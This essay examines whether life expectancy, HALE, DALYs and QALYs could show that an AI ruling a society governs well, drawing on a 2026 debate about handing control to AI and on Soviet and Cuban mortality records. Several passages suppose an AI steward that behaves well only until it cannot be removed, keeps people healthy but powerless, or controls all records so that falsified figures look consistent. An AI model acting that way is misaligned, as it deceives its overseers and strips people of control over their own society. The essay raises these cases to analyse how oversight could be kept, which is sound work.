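# Mortality, Longevity and Health-Adjusted Life Years as Evidence of Good AI Stewardship

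## How years of life are counted, and why they might be used to judge an AI in charge

Life expectancy and the health measures derived from it describe how long people live and in what condition. Demographers calculate life expectancy from death records. Epidemiologists and health economists add a judgment about the severity of illness to produce disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count healthy years lost, or quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count years lived, reduced for poor health. Governments and insurers use these measures to decide which treatments to pay for, international bodies use them to compare countries, and rulers of all kinds cite them when the figures improve.

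In late 2026, a dispute among people who build AI systems suggested a further use for these figures. The dispute concerns handover, the deliberate transfer of authority over a society's major decisions from people to an AI. An AI steward would be a system that held this authority lastingly and, according to those who put it in charge, used it for people's good. If one ever took charge, longer and healthier lives would be among the first evidence people offered that it governed well. No AI has yet held such authority, so judging how far to trust that evidence requires looking at how the figures work and how they have performed when states, hospitals and formulas were in charge.

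### The argument for handing over control

In October 2026 Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in his industry that AI will overtake human intelligence and then increasingly run companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his explanation that so many people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they like it. Ball does not like the prospect, but he conceded that he might be wrong, and that much of liberalism might have to go if companies run by AI alone began to beat their human competitors. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), the published text of the lecture, presents all this as a personal view that OpenAI may not share.

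A month later, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, described a reason to want AI in control rather than merely expect it. The argument, attributed to Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and others, is that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters and keep people from harming themselves better than any human can, refusing to hand it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Proponents compare this to driverless cars, which people would have good reason to prefer once statistics showed they were safer. Some Anthropic employees have come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than any person), and that in many cases it should, according to unnamed people who know the company's internal discussions.

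Some of this rests on Amodei's February 2026 remark to *The New York Times* that people would really want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Mills also quotes Amodei as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans make the worse decisions.

Amodei rejected the Axios report within hours. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI and thinks society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He does think that letting an AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is desirable in many cases and "will save a lot of lives". In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek that Amodei compared the question to old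 arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-government. Amodei therefore counts lives saved as a reason to let an AI do a job, but not as a reason to let it rule.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, a survey of the whole debate, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Amodei's own view makes little difference to whether the argument is sound.

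Executives at rival companies objected more loudly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, addressed the medical argument directly. If curing cancer means that people lose all agency and control, he said, that is "a terrible sales pitch". The Straits Times reported the remark in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Altman's objection assumes that AI could cure cancer, and it would hold even if every other disease vanished too, so no mortality figure, however good, could refute it. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement under the names of Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, accordingly called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

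Mowshowitz doubts that any of this amounts to a plan. Every alternative to handover that Mowshowitz knows of looks either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. In this view, company leaders who speak of human control have nothing better to propose. The verdict is harsh and perhaps premature, but if it is even partly right, firm opponents of handover also have reason to care how to tell a good AI steward from a bad one, because an AI might end up in charge despite their opposition.

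In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) briefly raises the question of how one would tell whether an AI in charge was governing well. The essay opens with a remark by someone who builds AI at one of the large companies and expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI god to end up ruling everyone. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everyone dying. According to Williams, the essay puts support for handover at 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community, and higher inside the companies, though this is one writer's estimate. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it.

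Teslo then turns to the essayist Scott Alexander. He would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, but only once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, meaning roughly that its aims matched what people want. Teslo adds in brackets that it is unclear how anybody could ever determine that.

The argument for handover includes the word "demonstrably", and an obvious way to demonstrate good stewardship is to compare deaths before and after an AI takes charge. A fall in deaths is public, hard to dispute, and wanted by nearly everyone. But Alexander's condition has to be met before the handover, and a whole society's death rates under an AI steward can be measured only afterwards. Until then, the only available record is of AI systems doing narrower jobs, with people watching and able to take the jobs away. Nobody knows whether a good record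 under those conditions predicts a good record without them.

The record on health and survival could also be excellent and the outcome still bad. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human work and thought, and that they lose this reason as AI supplies both. In the milder version of its scenario, "relative disempowerment", people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Growth and apparent prosperity may hide the change, and quality of life need never drop below today's level. In the harsher version, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper uses economic indicators such as GDP, but the same problem applies to health measures. Death rates would soon reflect the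 harsher version but could miss the milder one entirely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of influence over civilization's long-term course, with no realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people continue to survive and prosper. It adds that delegation alone does not meet this definition, since people may keep the power to replace the AI or revise the arrangement. Both papers reason about what could happen and do not report observed cases.

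### Life expectancy, from one year's deaths

The life expectancy reported in newspapers is nearly always *period* life expectancy, the average length of life if people lived their whole lives at one year's death rates. Statisticians can calculate it without waiting for anyone to grow old. They use the deaths in a single year to work out the chance of dying at each age, then apply those chances, age by age, to an imaginary group of newborns.

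The table below does this for an invented country, using 20-year age bands, though real life tables usually use one-year or five-year bands. It starts with a thousand people. Anyone who dies within a band is counted as having lived through half of it, or ten years. The last two columns concern health and are explained later.

| Age | Alive at the start | Share who die in the band | Deaths | Years lived in the band | Average health loss | Healthy years |
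|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 19,500 | 0.05 | 18,525 |
| 20–39 | 950 | 4% | 38 | 18,620 | 0.10 | 16,758 |
| 40–59 | 912 | 12.5% | 114 | 17,100 | 0.15 | 14,535 |
| 60–79 | 798 | 50% | 399 | 11,970 | 0.20 | 9,576 |
| 80–99 | 399 | 100% | 399 | 3,990 | 0.40 | 2,394 |
| All ages | | | 1,000 | 71,180 | | 61,788 |

In the row for ages 40 to 59, 912 people reach 40 and 114 of them die before 60. The 798 survivors live all twenty years of the band, which adds up to 15,960 years. The 114 who die are counted as living ten years each, which brings the total to 17,100. Repeating this for every row and adding the results gives 71,180 years for 1,000 people, so life expectancy at birth in this country is 71.2 years.

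The table also gives life expectancy at later ages. If *l* is the number of people who reach a given age, and *T* is the total number of years they will live after that age, then life expectancy at that age is *T* divided by *l*. The 798 people who reach 60 have 11,970 + 3,990 = 15,960 years ahead of them, an average of 20 each, so a sixty-year-old here can expect to reach 80. This is higher than life expectancy at birth, which is 71, because the average at birth includes people who die before 60.

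No actual generation lives through such a table, though people often forget this. Suppose an epidemic doubles the death rates of people in their sixties and seventies for one year. At those rates, only a quarter of people who reach 60 would live to 80, down from half, and life expectancy at birth would fall by four years to 67.2. It would be wrong to report that lives have become four years shorter, because the calculation assumes that the epidemic will still be going on in sixty years, when this year's babies turn sixty. If the epidemic ends within the year, life expectancy will recover and those babies will have lost almost nothing. Many countries saw this kind of drop and recovery around the covid pandemic.

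When medicine keeps improving, the error goes the other way and period life expectancy is too low. A child born now will turn sixty in six decades, and if the death rate at that age is lower then than it is today, the child's generation will live longer on average than its period figure. Cohort life expectancy is the average age a generation actually lives to, and demographers can know it for certain only after everyone in that generation has died.

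The period figure is attractive for judging a new ruler because it responds within a year to what the ruler does. It responds that quickly because it reflects only that year's deaths. If life expectancy stood at 95 in the tenth year of an AI steward's rule, the figure would describe deaths in year ten and would be the same even if a catastrophe followed in year eleven. It would also miss any harm that takes decades to kill people. Some writers expect superintelligence to double lifespans, but that is a prediction about the cohort figure, so one good year cannot confirm it.

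### Counting illness: HALE, DALYs and QALYs

A life table counts a year in a coma the same as a year in good health. Healthy life expectancy (HALE) instead counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. How much less depends on the condition's *disability weight*, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death) that researchers derive from surveys in which people compare states of health.

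The last two columns of the table apply the correction. Between ages 60 and 79, the average health loss is 0.20. Some people of that age are perfectly well and others are very ill, but on average they lack a fifth of full health, so their 11,970 years count as 9,576 healthy ones. The healthy years for all ages add up to 61,788, which gives a HALE of 61.8 years, more than nine below life expectancy. The gap in this invented country is close to the real one. Global life expectancy is in the low to middle seventies, and global HALE is roughly ten years lower.

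Both of these are averages over a population, and both count what people have. The DALY counts what they have lost. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, through early death or through illness, and the formula has a term for each:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with the condition × its disability weight)

The QALY goes back to counting what people have. It multiplies each year of life by a *quality weight*, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state that people judge to be as bad as death:

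QALYs = years lived × quality weight, added up over all the states that a person passes through

An example shows how the measures relate. A woman is in full health until 60, then lives for ten years with a condition that has a disability weight of 0.2. She dies at 70, an age at which she could have expected 18 more years. She contributes 70 years to life expectancy. She lost 10 × 0.2 = 2 years of healthy life to illness and 18 years to early death, for a total of 20 DALYs. If her quality weight during the illness was 0.8, she lived 60 + (10 × 0.8) = 68 QALYs. Her contribution to HALE is also 68 years.

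Her 68 QALYs and 20 DALYs add up to 88, the age she would have reached if she had lived another 18 years. For this woman, the two measures come from the same calculation, with the QALY counting the healthy years she had and the DALY counting those she lost. They seldom match this neatly in practice, because disability weights and quality weights come from different surveys with different questions and need not add up to 1 for a given condition.

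The other difference, which matters more for an AI steward, is that DALYs depend on a reference life expectancy and QALYs do not. The figure of 18 years lost assumes a number of years that a person of 70 should have left. The Global Burden of Disease study, the largest user of DALYs, takes this number from a single reference table that it applies to every country. If an AI's medicine made it possible to live to 150, and statisticians updated the table to match, a woman with the same history who still died at 70 would have lost 80 years to early death. Her total would rise from 20 DALYs to 82, while her QALYs would stay at 68 because they depend only on the life she had. Neither measure is mistaken, but whoever reports on the steward's performance can choose between them.

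Health economists mostly use the QALY to compare how much different treatments gain. Curing the woman's condition at 60, without lengthening her life, would have gained her 10 × 0.2 = 2 QALYs. Leaving the condition untreated and postponing her death by five years would have gained her 5 × 0.8 = 4. The same five years would have gained somebody in full health 5 QALYs, and much of the dispute about QALYs and disability starts from that difference.

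### What goes into a quality weight

The 0.8 has to come from somewhere. Most often it comes from a questionnaire, and one of the most widely used is the EQ-5D. It asks people about their health today under five headings:

1. Mobility: do they have problems walking about?
2. Self-care: do they have problems washing or dressing themselves?
3. Usual activities: do they have problems with work, study, housework, family or leisure?
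4. Pain or discomfort: how much do they have?
5. Anxiety or depression: how anxious or depressed are they?

In the newer version, each of the five questions has five possible answers, ranging from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 possible states of health.

Researchers commonly use the *time trade-off* to convert a completed form into a number between 0 and 1. They ask a member of the general public, usually someone who is not in the health state described, to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying, and to compare that with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If eight years in full health are as good to the respondent as ten years in the state, the quality weight is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

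Some states are so bad that people would accept no time in them. For these, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and again looks for the shorter healthy life that the respondent considers just as good. If that life is six years long, the respondent would give up four of the added healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. The weight is then (6 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.4, and the negative value means the respondent considers the state worse than death. Each respondent values only a handful of the 3,125 states, and a statistical model estimates the weights for the rest.

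None of the five questions covers whether a person may vote, refuse a treatment, choose an occupation, or have any say in what happens to their society. Someone with none of these freedoms can still answer "no problems" to all five and receive the maximum quality weight of 1. The omission is reasonable in a tool designed to compare treatments, since a hip replacement doesn't usually affect anyone's right to vote. It becomes a problem only when the tool is used to judge a government, including one run by an AI.

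Lost freedom can still lower the score indirectly. People who resent losing it may report anxiety or depression, and people the steward keeps from their work may report trouble with usual activities. But the loss counts only if it causes distress or interrupts their routine. People who have stopped minding score as high as people who are free, and so do people the steward has made too comfortable to mind.

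The time trade-off method could be used to measure how much people value having a say in decisions. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave humans "like pet Labradors", according to The Straits Times. An interviewer could describe ten years of living that way, healthy and well fed, and ask how many of those years the respondent would give up to have a say during the rest. Answers would probably vary a good deal, with some people giving up nothing. The standard weights do not include any such question, so an AI steward could take away everyone's say without losing any QALYs, except through the distress this caused.

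### What a rise in life expectancy would be evidence of

If a society hands control to an AI and life expectancy then rises, how much should that change anyone's mind about the AI?

The tool for questions like this is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The example below compares three kinds of AI that might be in charge: one that is benevolent, one that keeps people alive but powerless, and one that neglects people and leaves their health unmanaged. The probabilities are invented to show the reasoning.

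| Kind of AI in charge | Chance that life expectancy rises | Chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Keeps people alive but powerless | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neglectful | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A rise favours benevolence over neglect by 0.95 to 0.20, or 4.75 to 1, which is respectable evidence. It favours benevolence over powerless safety by 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Someone who started with an equal chance of 33 per cent for each of the three would end up at 46 per cent for benevolence, 44 for powerless safety and 10 for neglect. The rise makes a benevolent AI more likely, but it makes an AI that keeps people powerless more likely by almost as much.

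More years of rising life expectancy would add only limited evidence that an AI is benevolent. If life expectancy rose ten years running, and each rise were a separate piece of evidence, the rises would favor benevolence over neglect by nearly six million to 1, but over powerless safety by only 1.7 to 1. Ten good years would thus distinguish benevolence from powerless safety less well than a single good year distinguishes it from neglect. Even these ratios are too high, because successive rises tend to share a cause (one new drug can lower deaths for a decade), so the later ones add little evidence. An AI that behaved well only until nobody could remove it would produce the rises just as reliably as a benevolent one, so the ratio between those two would stay at 1 to 1 however many years passed. Teslo's question has the most force against that possibility.

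The 0.90 is the easiest figure in this example to dispute. An AI that kept people powerless might also look after them worse, since people who cannot complain or vote may get bad hospitals and bad water. If the chance of a rise under such an AI is 0.60 instead, the ratio in favour of benevolence increases to about 1.6 to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends a good deal on whether people's health suffers under rulers who answer to nobody. Human history provides some evidence on this, but it may not settle the matter for an AI, which could in principle detect bad water without anyone complaining.

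If life expectancy failed to rise (the right-hand column), this would favour neglect over benevolence by 0.80 to 0.05, or 16 to 1. That is more than three times as strong as the evidence a rise would provide for benevolence. The comparison assumes that the steward would keep publishing the figures even when they were bad, though it would quite possibly also be the one keeping the death records.

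## The Soviet Union: death rates that showed what the government hid

In 1967, on the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called life expectancy "a summary, as it were, of all that is being done for man". He said it had risen from only 32 years in old Russia to 70, among the highest in the world. Tolts (2001) quotes the speech in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* and adds that life expectancy had in fact been decreasing since 1965. Within a decade of the speech, Soviet officials had stopped publishing most of the figures needed to judge the government by life expectancy.

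Foreigners applied it anyway. Their findings are probably the best historical argument for judging rulers by deaths, though changes in Russian death rates after 1985 complicate that argument a good deal.

### The rise and the fall

The gains that Brezhnev boasted of were real. Nick Eberstadt wrote in The New York Review of Books that life expectancy rose from perhaps 30 years in Russia in 1897 to 68.7 in the Soviet Union by the late 1950s, when it had caught up with life expectancy in the United States. By 1960 a Soviet baby was more likely to survive its first year than an Italian or Austrian one, and people in Soviet Central Asia were living fifteen years longer than Iranians. Vaccines, antibiotics, free medical care and hygiene campaigns all helped, according to *Turning Science into Fiction?*, Lovett's history of how Soviet censors handled population research. Life expectancy peaked at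 just over 70 in 1964.

That peak is a period figure for a single year, so anyone who judged Soviet rule by it would have missed the worst of that rule. Tolts cites estimates of about seven million deaths from forced collectivisation and the famine of 1932–33, and perhaps two million more in the Great Terror later that decade.

Then men began to die younger. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* reports that male life expectancy in Russia fell from 64.4 years in 1965 to 61.7 in 1984, while women's barely changed, from 73.0 to 73.8. According to Lovett, male life expectancy in the Soviet Union as a whole fell by about three and a half years under Brezhnev. People in middle age fared worst. Eberstadt found that between 1960 and 1975 death rates rose by almost 20 per cent for people in their fifties and by more than 30 per cent for those in their forties.

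Infant mortality seemed to rise too. The number of children per thousand live births who died before their first birthday fell from 35.3 in 1960 to 22.9 in 1971, then rose to 31.4 by 1976. That is an increase of 37 per cent in five years. Anderson and Silver, in *Growth and Diversity of the Population of the Soviet Union*, put the increase at 24 per cent in the towns and 56 per cent in the countryside.

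Officials at the Central Statistical Administration now had to protect a leader's boast. Their usual life tables covered two years at a time, and those for 1969–70 and 1970–71 gave 69.34 and 69.4 years, which round to 69. So they published a table for a single year, from mid-1970 to mid-1971, which gave 70. Later they published one for four years, which gave 69.50, just enough to round up. Tolts pieced this together from tables that the government released in the late 1980s. The differences were only a few weeks of life, but they show how officials can distort a measure once a ruler has used it as proof of success.

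Soviet officials published no infant mortality rates after 1975. For years afterwards, the statistical yearbook repeated that only 3.2 per cent of newborns died before the age of five. By 1976, the unpublished rate for the first year of life alone was 3.1 per cent. If the yearbook's figure had been right, almost no children would have died between the ages of one and five.

### Reading the fragments

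In September 1980 the US Census Bureau published *Rising infant mortality in the U.S.S.R. in the 1970's* (Davis and Feshbach, 1980), a study by two specialists in Soviet health and population. They used only material that Soviet agencies had published, including national rates up to the mid-1970s and scattered local reports after that. Feshbach used this material to estimate the current infant mortality rate, allowing for the roughly 14 per cent of infant deaths that Soviet totals left out, and concluded that it might be as high as 40 per thousand. The rates in Western Europe and the United States were below 13.

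The Soviet government resumed publication in October 1986, so these estimates can be checked. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported official infant death rates of 24.7 for 1970, 27.3 for 1980 and 26 for 1985. Davis and Feshbach were therefore right that the rate had risen, but their figure of 40 for 1980 looks too high. Adding a quarter to the official 27.3, to allow for the narrower Soviet definition of an infant death, gives only about 34. Eberstadt did better with adult men, whose life expectancy he thought had fallen by as much as four years. Without the official series, outsiders could still tell whether death rates were rising or falling, and roughly by how much for adults, but not how many babies were dying.

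The missing figures were also a clue. The CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"*, which preserves an unsigned commentary on the debate over Davis and Feshbach's findings, remarked that the silence after 1975 "speaks volumes". Infant death rates were still published for Belorussia and the Baltic republics, where they were comparatively low, which suggested that the unpublished rates were worse. But Soviet censors also suppressed the number of boys and girls among newborns, because the army didn't want foreigners counting future conscripts. Tolts attributes the loss of infant mortality and of death rates by age to politics, and the loss of much of the other data to the armed forces. A reader in 1977 who took every gap as a sign of disaster would therefore have been wrong about some of them.

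Emmanuel Todd, a French researcher then in his mid-twenties, forecast in *La chute finale* (1976) that "in ten, twenty or thirty years" an astonished world would witness the dissolution of the Soviet Union, as translated in Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*. It dissolved fifteen years after the book appeared. Todd also looked at suicide and economic productivity, but in ICES's *Interview Emmanuel Todd* (2023) he calls infant mortality his favourite indicator and says its rise between 1970 and 1974 first made him sense that the Soviet system might collapse.

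Todd's forecast is impressive, but people have perhaps made too much of it. Thirty years is a long window for a prediction. Other writers had predicted a Soviet collapse on quite different grounds, and nobody has counted the countries where infant mortality rose for a few years and the state survived. Also, the rise in Soviet infant mortality that Todd relied on may not have happened.

### More deaths, or more deaths written down?

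Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver, American specialists in Soviet population statistics, argued in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (1986) that the evidence for a real increase after 1971 was weak. Around 1970 Soviet officials had been trying to register births and deaths more completely, and better registration raises the reported rate even if no more babies die.

Better registration can raise the official infant death rate considerably. Suppose the true rate stays at 35 deaths per thousand births. If clerks register 65 per cent of those deaths, the official rate is about 23. If they register 90 per cent a few years later, it is 31.5. These made-up registration rates reproduce almost the whole Soviet rise with no change in how many babies died. The steeper increase in the countryside fits this explanation, since rural registration had more room to improve, but it fits worsening rural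 hospitals equally well.

A similar problem affects the data on old people. According to Anderson and Silver's *Issues of Data Quality in Assessing Mortality Trends and Levels* (1997), Soviet statisticians distrusted the reported ages of the elderly, so they replaced the recorded death rates above a certain age with a mathematical curve. The curve began at age 90 in the life table for 1958–59, at 70 in the table for 1968–71 and at 63 in the table for 1984–85. Each change lowered the calculated life expectancy, so some of the decline in life expectancy came from better methods.

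Anderson and Silver accept the adult figures for Russia and Latvia, where death rates rose at ages where both problems are small. *Man-made Disaster* avoids the infant dispute by starting the count at age 15, and the Soviet Union also fell further behind western Europe on that measure throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

The most useful evidence on children comes from their heights and birth weights rather than from death records. *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2003) collects decades of measurements that Soviet researchers made in schools and maternity wards. Children born in the mid-1950s were between the 10th and 25th percentile of American heights for their age. By the late 1960s Soviet children had reached about the 40th percentile, but heights and birth weights then declined. Although more complete registration of infant deaths could raise the recorded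 death rate, it would not make living children shorter. Something had therefore probably gone wrong for children too, even if the 37 per cent exaggerates it.

### Sen's case for counting deaths

Economic data from those years gave little sign of trouble. Brainerd notes that, on Western estimates, Soviet output per head grew an average of 3.3 per cent a year from 1950 to 1980, the same as in the rich countries of the OECD and well above the American 1.9 per cent. Even in the 1970s, Soviet growth kept pace with both. Household consumption also rose.

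The economist Amartya Sen (1998), in *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure*, gives general reasons why death rates can pick up what such figures miss. He starts from the claim that quality of life depends on physical and social conditions as well as money. His examples include the diseases that circulate where a person lives, the availability of health care and insurance, basic education, order in the cities, and whether modern medical knowledge reaches the villages. Because these conditions influence who lives and who dies, mortality statistics draw attention to policy failures in all of them. They can also reveal inequality, including bias against women and girls.

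Death rates can reveal inequality that income data miss. Researchers normally record income by household, and a household can be comfortable while its daughters go without a doctor. Deaths are recorded for individuals, so researchers can sort them by sex, age and district. Sorting by sex exposed trouble among Soviet men. In Russia, the gap between women's and men's life expectancy widened from 8.6 years in 1965 to 12.1 in 1984, and an average over both sexes would have hidden much of that change.

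Sen treats mortality as an indicator only of *economic* success and failure. His argument gives a reason to prefer death rates to national income when judging whether a society meets its people's basic needs, but it doesn't imply that people who live long have any say in how they are governed. Death rates also don't show whether a government protects people's health by persuasion or by force, and the Soviet Union soon used force.

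### Longer lives with less vodka, shorter lives with more freedom

In May 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, began a campaign against alcohol, though few people had asked for one. The state cut production, raised prices and limited where and when shops could sell alcohol. Within a few years Russian men had regained the nearly three years of life expectancy they had lost since the mid-1960s, and women had passed their earlier level. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* finds that early deaths among men fell abruptly at the same time in all the former Soviet countries it covers, and attributes the falls to the campaign.

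The government then dropped the restrictions, and alcohol became easy to get again. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Russians could now vote in contested elections, read what they liked and travel abroad, but they died in numbers not seen in peacetime for decades. Male life expectancy fell by six years between 1990 and 1994, to 57.4, and women's fell to 71.7. The rate of premature death among Russian men rose from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000 in those four years.

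Russians had a lower life expectancy in 1994, with a free press, than in 1984, under censorship and one-party rule. If life expectancy measured how well a country is governed, they would have been better governed in 1984. Some people would accept that conclusion, but whether it is right depends on what caused the additional deaths, and researchers still disagree about that.

Some researchers point to drinking. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* reports that working-age deaths, especially from alcohol-related causes and from accidents and violence, kept Russian life expectancy low and caused its sharp swings. The background to *The HIM (Health for Izhevsk Men) trial protocol*, a study of drinking in one Russian city, adds evidence about bouts of drunkenness lasting days and the drinking of alcohol not meant for consumption. Others emphasise the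 shock of the change to capitalism. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* describes the theory that stress caused heart disease directly and also drove people to drink, while successive changes in health policy removed programmes that might have helped. In support, it notes that the Baltic states recovered quickly in the late 1990s, while Russia, with its continuing upheavals, did not.

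These explanations overlap, since a man could be frightened, out of work and drinking cheap vodka all at once. Alcohol can explain both the improvement after 1985 and the collapse after 1990. It also fits the ages of the people who died, since economic turmoil often kills infants and the elderly, and *The burden of disease in Russia* did not find that pattern. But alcohol alone doesn't explain why people drank so much more, or why death rates in the Baltic states diverged from Russia's.

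It is also hard to know whom to blame, because deaths that one government caused or merely postponed can show up in the figures of the next. Some men whom the campaign saved in 1986 may have died in 1992 instead, in which case part of the fall only reversed the earlier gain. Brainerd suggests that poor conditions in the 1970s helped cause the deaths of the 1990s, because heart disease and strokes can originate in infancy. People born in the 1970s were 24 at most in 1994, so this cannot account for much of the crisis, though bad conditions earlier in the century might account for more.

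Life expectancy moved with alcohol and economic disorder, and it rose and fell under free and unfree governments alike, so these figures don't show that political freedom raises death rates. In the late 1980s people lived longer as censorship loosened, and Latvia, which suffered almost as badly as Russia up to 1994, then recovered without giving up its elections. The vodka campaign is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI steward. A system that cared only about survival would have good evidence for controlling what people drink, and doing so would improve its mortality figures.

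### Checking a government's count

The Soviet government under Brezhnev mostly withheld statistics rather than inventing them. When the archives opened, Brainerd found that the deaths recorded by age and region almost always added up to the national totals and agreed with the published ones. This rules out a second, secret set of records at that level, but not false reporting lower down. Lovett cites testimony that a whole network of hospitals obscured infant deaths before the figures reached a statistical office.

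Under Stalin, the government did invent figures. In 1934 he announced a population of 168 million, when his own statisticians put it at about 160.5 million. A census in 1937 found 162 million. The authorities kept the result secret and arrested many of the people responsible for the census. They executed three successive heads of the statistical administration in those years.

The census was dangerous because it allowed an *excess-death estimate*, a calculation of how many more people died than would be expected in normal times. Where deaths are reliably registered, demographers can subtract the usual number from the number recorded. Otherwise, they can compare two censuses. Imagine a country of 100 million people that has 20 million births over ten years and would normally have 10 million deaths. The next census should find 110 million people. If it finds 105 million, the other 5 million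 have died, emigrated or been missed by the count. The method is rough. During the Soviet famine, the registration of births and deaths nearly collapsed in some areas, and Tolts says the problem of estimating the losses has no exact solution. But a government that wants to hide the deaths has to falsify its census as well as its death records.

In the 1939 census, Stalin's officials tried to disguise the losses from collectivisation and famine by adding the forms of about 759,000 people living elsewhere to the rural populations of Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Tolts noticed that 92.3 per cent of the people added were male, close to the 91.6 per cent in the labour camps. He concluded that they were almost certainly prisoners held in Russia.

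Demographers catch many errors this way, by looking for numbers that cannot all be true. The 1970 Soviet census counted more children aged 11 to 15 than the 1959 census had counted at ages 0 to 4. These were the same children, so the 1959 census must have missed some. Reported infant deaths were lowest in December and highest in January, year after year, which no disease would explain. Anderson and Silver list both examples and warn against assuming that every such error is fraud. The method works only because human forgers and clerks are careless, and an AI steward that kept all of a society's records could make them consistent.

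A second list of deaths, compiled by somebody else, is a stronger check. For example, a district's official register might contain 900 deaths, while independent interviewers going from house to house find 800, of which 720 are also in the register. The interviewers have found 720 of the 900 registered deaths, or 80 per cent. If they also found 80 per cent of all deaths, the true total is 1,000 and the register missed 100. This estimate depends on the two lists being independent. It would also miss deaths that neither list could include, such as those of Soviet prisoners and exiles, which were not reported to the statistical administration.

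Surveys can also estimate child mortality without the register, by asking women how many children they have borne and how many have died. In the former Soviet republics, such surveys almost always give higher child mortality than the official statistics, according to *Progress towards the achievement of MDG4 in the Commonwealth of Independent States*. In Kyrgyzstan, the official trend was wrong too. *Infant mortality in Kyrgyzstan before and after the break-up* (2013) combined several sources and found that infant mortality abruptly stopped declining in the decade after independence, while the official record showed it still falling.

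All these checks need people whom the government being judged does not control. The Soviet statisticians who counted honestly in 1937 had no independent institution to back them, as Davis and Feshbach had in the US Census Bureau. If an AI steward governed one country, demographers in other countries could check its death rates, as foreigners checked the Soviet Union's. If it governed every country, its subjects would need their own interviewers, with the right to visit any household and publish what they heard.

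## Cuba: low infant mortality as a government's credential

Cuba's Communist government has published its infant mortality rate for decades and still does now that the rate is rising, whereas Soviet officials stopped publishing theirs when it began to rise. While Cuba's rate was low, admirers tended to draw three conclusions from it at once: that few Cuban babies die, that the government is the reason, and that the country is therefore well ruled. There is fairly good evidence that few babies died and mixed evidence that the government deserves the credit, but the rate is very weak evidence of how Cubans are ruled.

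McGuire and Frankel write in *Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900–1959* that Cuba's leaders regard infant mortality as a telling sign of what their social policies have achieved. Some foreign admirers are more careful. In a column excerpted in KFF's *NYT Columnist Nicholas Kristof Compares Cuban, U.S. Health Care Systems*, Kristof called Cuba "poor and repressive" but thought the United States could learn from its health care. He compared Cuba's official rate of 4.0 infant deaths per thousand births with the American 5.9, but noted that people dispute the Cuban figure.

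### The official figures

Cuba's record on mortality was already good before the 1959 revolution. McGuire and Frankel found that it had led Latin America in reducing mortality over the first six decades of the twentieth century.

*Facts & Figures*, a digest of statistics from Cuba's health ministry, puts infant mortality at 38.7 per thousand births in 1970. The rate was down to 5.8 by 2004, and in 2013 it reached 4.2, then the lowest in the country's history, as OnCubaNews reported in *Cuba closes 2013 with the lowest infant mortality rate in its history* (2014). It was still about 4 in 2020.

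Cuba's infant mortality rate then more than doubled. The ministry's figure for 2025 is 9.9 per 1,000 live births, up from 7.1 a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba’s Infant Deaths Jump to 9.9 per 1,000* (2026). Pena's *Guantánamo Faces Critical Infant Mortality Rates as Communist Party Demands "Immediate" Action* (2026) reports a rate of 14 in the province of Guantánamo for the first eight months of 2026, though a single province's rate over eight months can vary a lot by chance.

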